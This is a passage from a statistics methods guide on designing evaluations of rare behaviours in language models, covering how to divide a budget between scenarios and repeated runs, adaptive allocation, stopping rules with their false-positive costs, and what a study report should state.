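Fitting a smooth distribution to the pilot data and then trying higher and lower values is safer than drawing artificial studies directly from the pilot with replacement, although direct drawing needs fewer assumptions. Buchanan, Elsherif and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy in parameter estimation and simulation approaches for sample-size planning*, draw directly from pilot data to find how many participants a study needs to measure most of its items precisely. They found that pilots of 20 or 25 participants gave unstable answers, and they suggest a minimum of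 about 30. For a rare behaviour, 30 scenarios are not enough, because at a prevalence of 8% they contain only two or three high-outcome cases on average. All the high-outcome cases in an artificial study of 230 scenarios would then be copies of those few. Buchanan and colleagues also advise caution about using this method to estimate power, especially when the simulated samples are larger than the pilot.

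### Dividing a budget between items and runs

More runs make each scenario's measured rate more reliable, but they leave less money for new scenarios. Suppose a new scenario costs as much as $c$ runs. If writing and checking a scenario costs $5 and a run costs 10 cents, $c$ is 50. With $K$ runs per scenario, a budget worth $B$ runs pays for

$$n = \frac{B}{c+K}$$

scenarios. The measured correlation equals the true one times the square root of the reliability, $K/(K+m)$, where $m$ describes the run-to-run noise and is 2 under the Beta distribution. A correlation is easiest to detect when its size times $\sqrt{n}$ is largest, so the best $K$ maximises

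$$\frac{K}{K+m}\times\frac{B}{c+K}$$

This is the same as minimising $(K+m)(K+c)/K$, which multiplies out to $K + m + c + mc/K$. As $K$ rises, the first term grows and the last one shrinks. The sum is smallest where the two are equal:

$$K = \sqrt{c\,m}$$

With $c = 50$ and $m = 2$, the best choice is ten runs per scenario, as in the invented study. Its 100 scenarios, including their runs, then cost as much as 6,000 runs. The table shows other ways to spend the same budget.

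| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Reliability | Smallest true correlation detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 115 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 109 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 85 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 60 | 0.96 | 0.36 |

Any number of runs from 5 to 20 works almost equally well, so rough guesses at $c$ and $m$ are good enough. Broadwater's short test implies an $m$ of about 0.26, for which the best number of runs is only about four.

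Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, derived an equivalent rule for psychological tests. It can be used to check an allocation, because at the best allocation the reliability equals the share of the budget not spent on measurement. That holds here, since runs take 10/60 of the budget, or 17%, and the reliability is 83%.

When new scenarios cost almost nothing, for example because a model writes them and nobody checks them, the best number of runs per scenario under the formula is one, the minimum. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same answer for a different statistic, assuming that prompts are free and unlimited. But one run per scenario gives no information about how much runs vary. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, solve this by repeating a random subset.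 With a budget of 1,100 outputs for 880 coding tasks, they ran every task once and 220 of them a second time. In 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave narrower intervals for the average score on those tasks than picking runs at random, with a median reduction of 31%.

The best plan also depends on how many items are available. In a pilot analysis of the MMLU benchmark, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributed about 80% of the variance to differences between items. It therefore recommends adding items first, and rewording the prompts only when there are no more items to add.

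The formula assumes that scenarios are independent, that each has the same number of runs, and that cost rises in proportion to the numbers of scenarios and runs. It applies to Pearson's correlation, so for an AUC or a rank correlation with many ties, the researcher should compare several values of $K$ in the simulation. For templates and their variants, a similar calculation gives $\sqrt{(C/d)(1-r)/r}$ as the best number of variants per template for estimating a mean, where $C$ is the cost of a new template, $d$ is the cost of a variant including its runs, and $r$ is the within-cluster correlation. If a template costs ten times as much as a variant and $r$ is 0.3, about five variants per template are best.

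### When the goal is to identify high-outcome cases

Ellis's rule is for research on groups, and he notes that decisions about individuals need a different standard. So do decisions about single scenarios. For a scenario with a true rate of 40%, ten runs give a 37% chance of a wrong label, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 65 runs. Running every scenario that often would be wasteful, since most have rates far below the cut-off.

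*Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, proposes giving every question a few runs, then dividing the remaining runs in proportion to how much each question's results varied. If questions are classified by whether their true rate is above or below one half, this method gives more runs to those that are hardest to classify. However, a question with identical results in the first few runs has an estimated variation of zero and gets no more runs. With three initial runs, this happens to one in four questions whose true rate is one half.

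*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) instead uses an adaptive method that keeps rerunning prompts that could still fall on either side of a threshold. This can leave other prompts untested when the budget is small. After an average of two runs per prompt, the method had tested every prompt in three benchmarks but only 51% in JailbreakBench, so its estimates for the other 49% came entirely from its starting assumptions.

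Under the cut-off of five runs in ten, a scenario that shows no behaviour in its first six runs can't become a high-outcome case. Stopping such scenarios after six runs would save at least 280 of the invented study's 1,000 runs without changing any labels. But it would lose information that a rank correlation uses, because some of these scenarios would have shown the behaviour in their last four runs.

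### When to stop collecting data

If the number of scenarios is fixed, the researcher knows what the study will cost but not how many high-outcome cases it will find. The researcher can instead fix the number of high-outcome cases and run scenarios in random order until that many have appeared. At a prevalence of 8%, finding 18 cases takes 225 scenarios on average, and between about 150 and 315 in 90% of studies. Fixing the number of cases makes the precision of the AUC fairly predictable, even if the pilot gave the wrong prevalence. An interval of plus or minus 0.05 would require over 100 cases.

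This rule doesn't inflate false positives, because it doesn't depend on the forecasts and the researcher tests them only once. It biases the prevalence estimate slightly upward, since the last scenario is always a high-outcome case. Leaving that scenario out corrects the bias, so 18 cases in 225 scenarios give an estimate of 17/224, or 7.6%. The researcher should also set a maximum number of scenarios, because at a prevalence of 1% the search would take about 1,800.

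Stopping at the first significant result is a different matter. Even if the forecasts are useless, their measured correlation with the outcomes drifts up and down as data arrive, and each test is another chance to catch it at an extreme. A researcher who stops on significance but continues otherwise keeps the false alarms and gives every non-significant result another chance. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the effect for tests at equal intervals:

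| Number of tests | False positive rate when each test uses 5% | Level per test that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Testing after every ten scenarios up to 100 would therefore raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 19%. Albers (2019) points out in *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing* that this practice also exaggerates the effect, because data collection stops when the estimate happens to be large. The stricter levels in the last column correct the false positive rate, provided the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. Pocock's figures assume roughly normal estimates, so the early tests need exact or permutation P values if they include only one or two high-outcome cases.

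Other methods allow a researcher to check the results after every item. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies one to leaderboards. For each pair of models, the method tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets on every item that the first model will outscore the second. If the first model is no better, the wealth can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most 5%. Reaching that level is therefore valid evidence that the first model is better, whenever it happens, although comparing many models requires a further correction. In the paper's simulation of six equally good models checked 200 times, ordinary 95% intervals for the rankings made at least one error in 30% to 51% of runs. The method works on average scores, so testing an AUC would need a different version.

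A researcher can also stop testing once the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing an item or a whole group of items when its credible interval is narrow enough. In nine test settings of about 2,000 trials each, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

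For rare behaviours, stopping data collection once the interval is narrow enough can favour estimates that are too low, because those have the narrowest intervals. Optstop compensates by treating the interval as five times wider when the measured rate is below 1%, but by default it makes no such adjustment at 8%. It also monitors the average score, which may become precise long before the sample contains enough high-outcome cases to test a predictor.

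### What to report

Many papers leave out the numbers that readers need to judge a study's precision. Among the human evaluations that Card and colleagues surveyed, 34% didn't state the number of ratings per item, and for 7% even the number of items was unclear. A complete report of the invented study would fit in a short table:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Items | 100 scenarios, none excluded |
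| Clusters | None; the researcher wrote each scenario separately |
| Runs | 10 per scenario, 1,000 in all |
| Cut-off | Behaviour in at least half the runs, chosen before the analysis |
| High-outcome cases | 8 |
| Ties | 70 scenarios tie at zero; no ties among the forecasts |
| Result | AUC 0.80, 95% interval 0.59 to 0.92 |
| Interval method | DeLong standard error, logit scale |
| Stopping rule | Fixed at 100 scenarios, with one analysis at the end |
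| Smallest effect detected with 80% power | AUC of about 0.8 |

If the scenarios come from templates, the report should also give the number of templates that produced the high-outcome cases. If the researcher screened a larger pool to find those cases, the report should give the pool's size and the selection probabilities.

The researcher should also publish one row of data per scenario, with its template, the forecast, the number of runs and the number that showed the behaviour. Sensitive scenario text can stay private. Readers can use these rows to try other cut-offs, resample by template or compare two predictors on the same items. With such data for Bloom's 40 transcripts, anyone could run the paired test between its two best judges. The next researcher could also use the rows as a realistic distribution of outcomes to simulate from.
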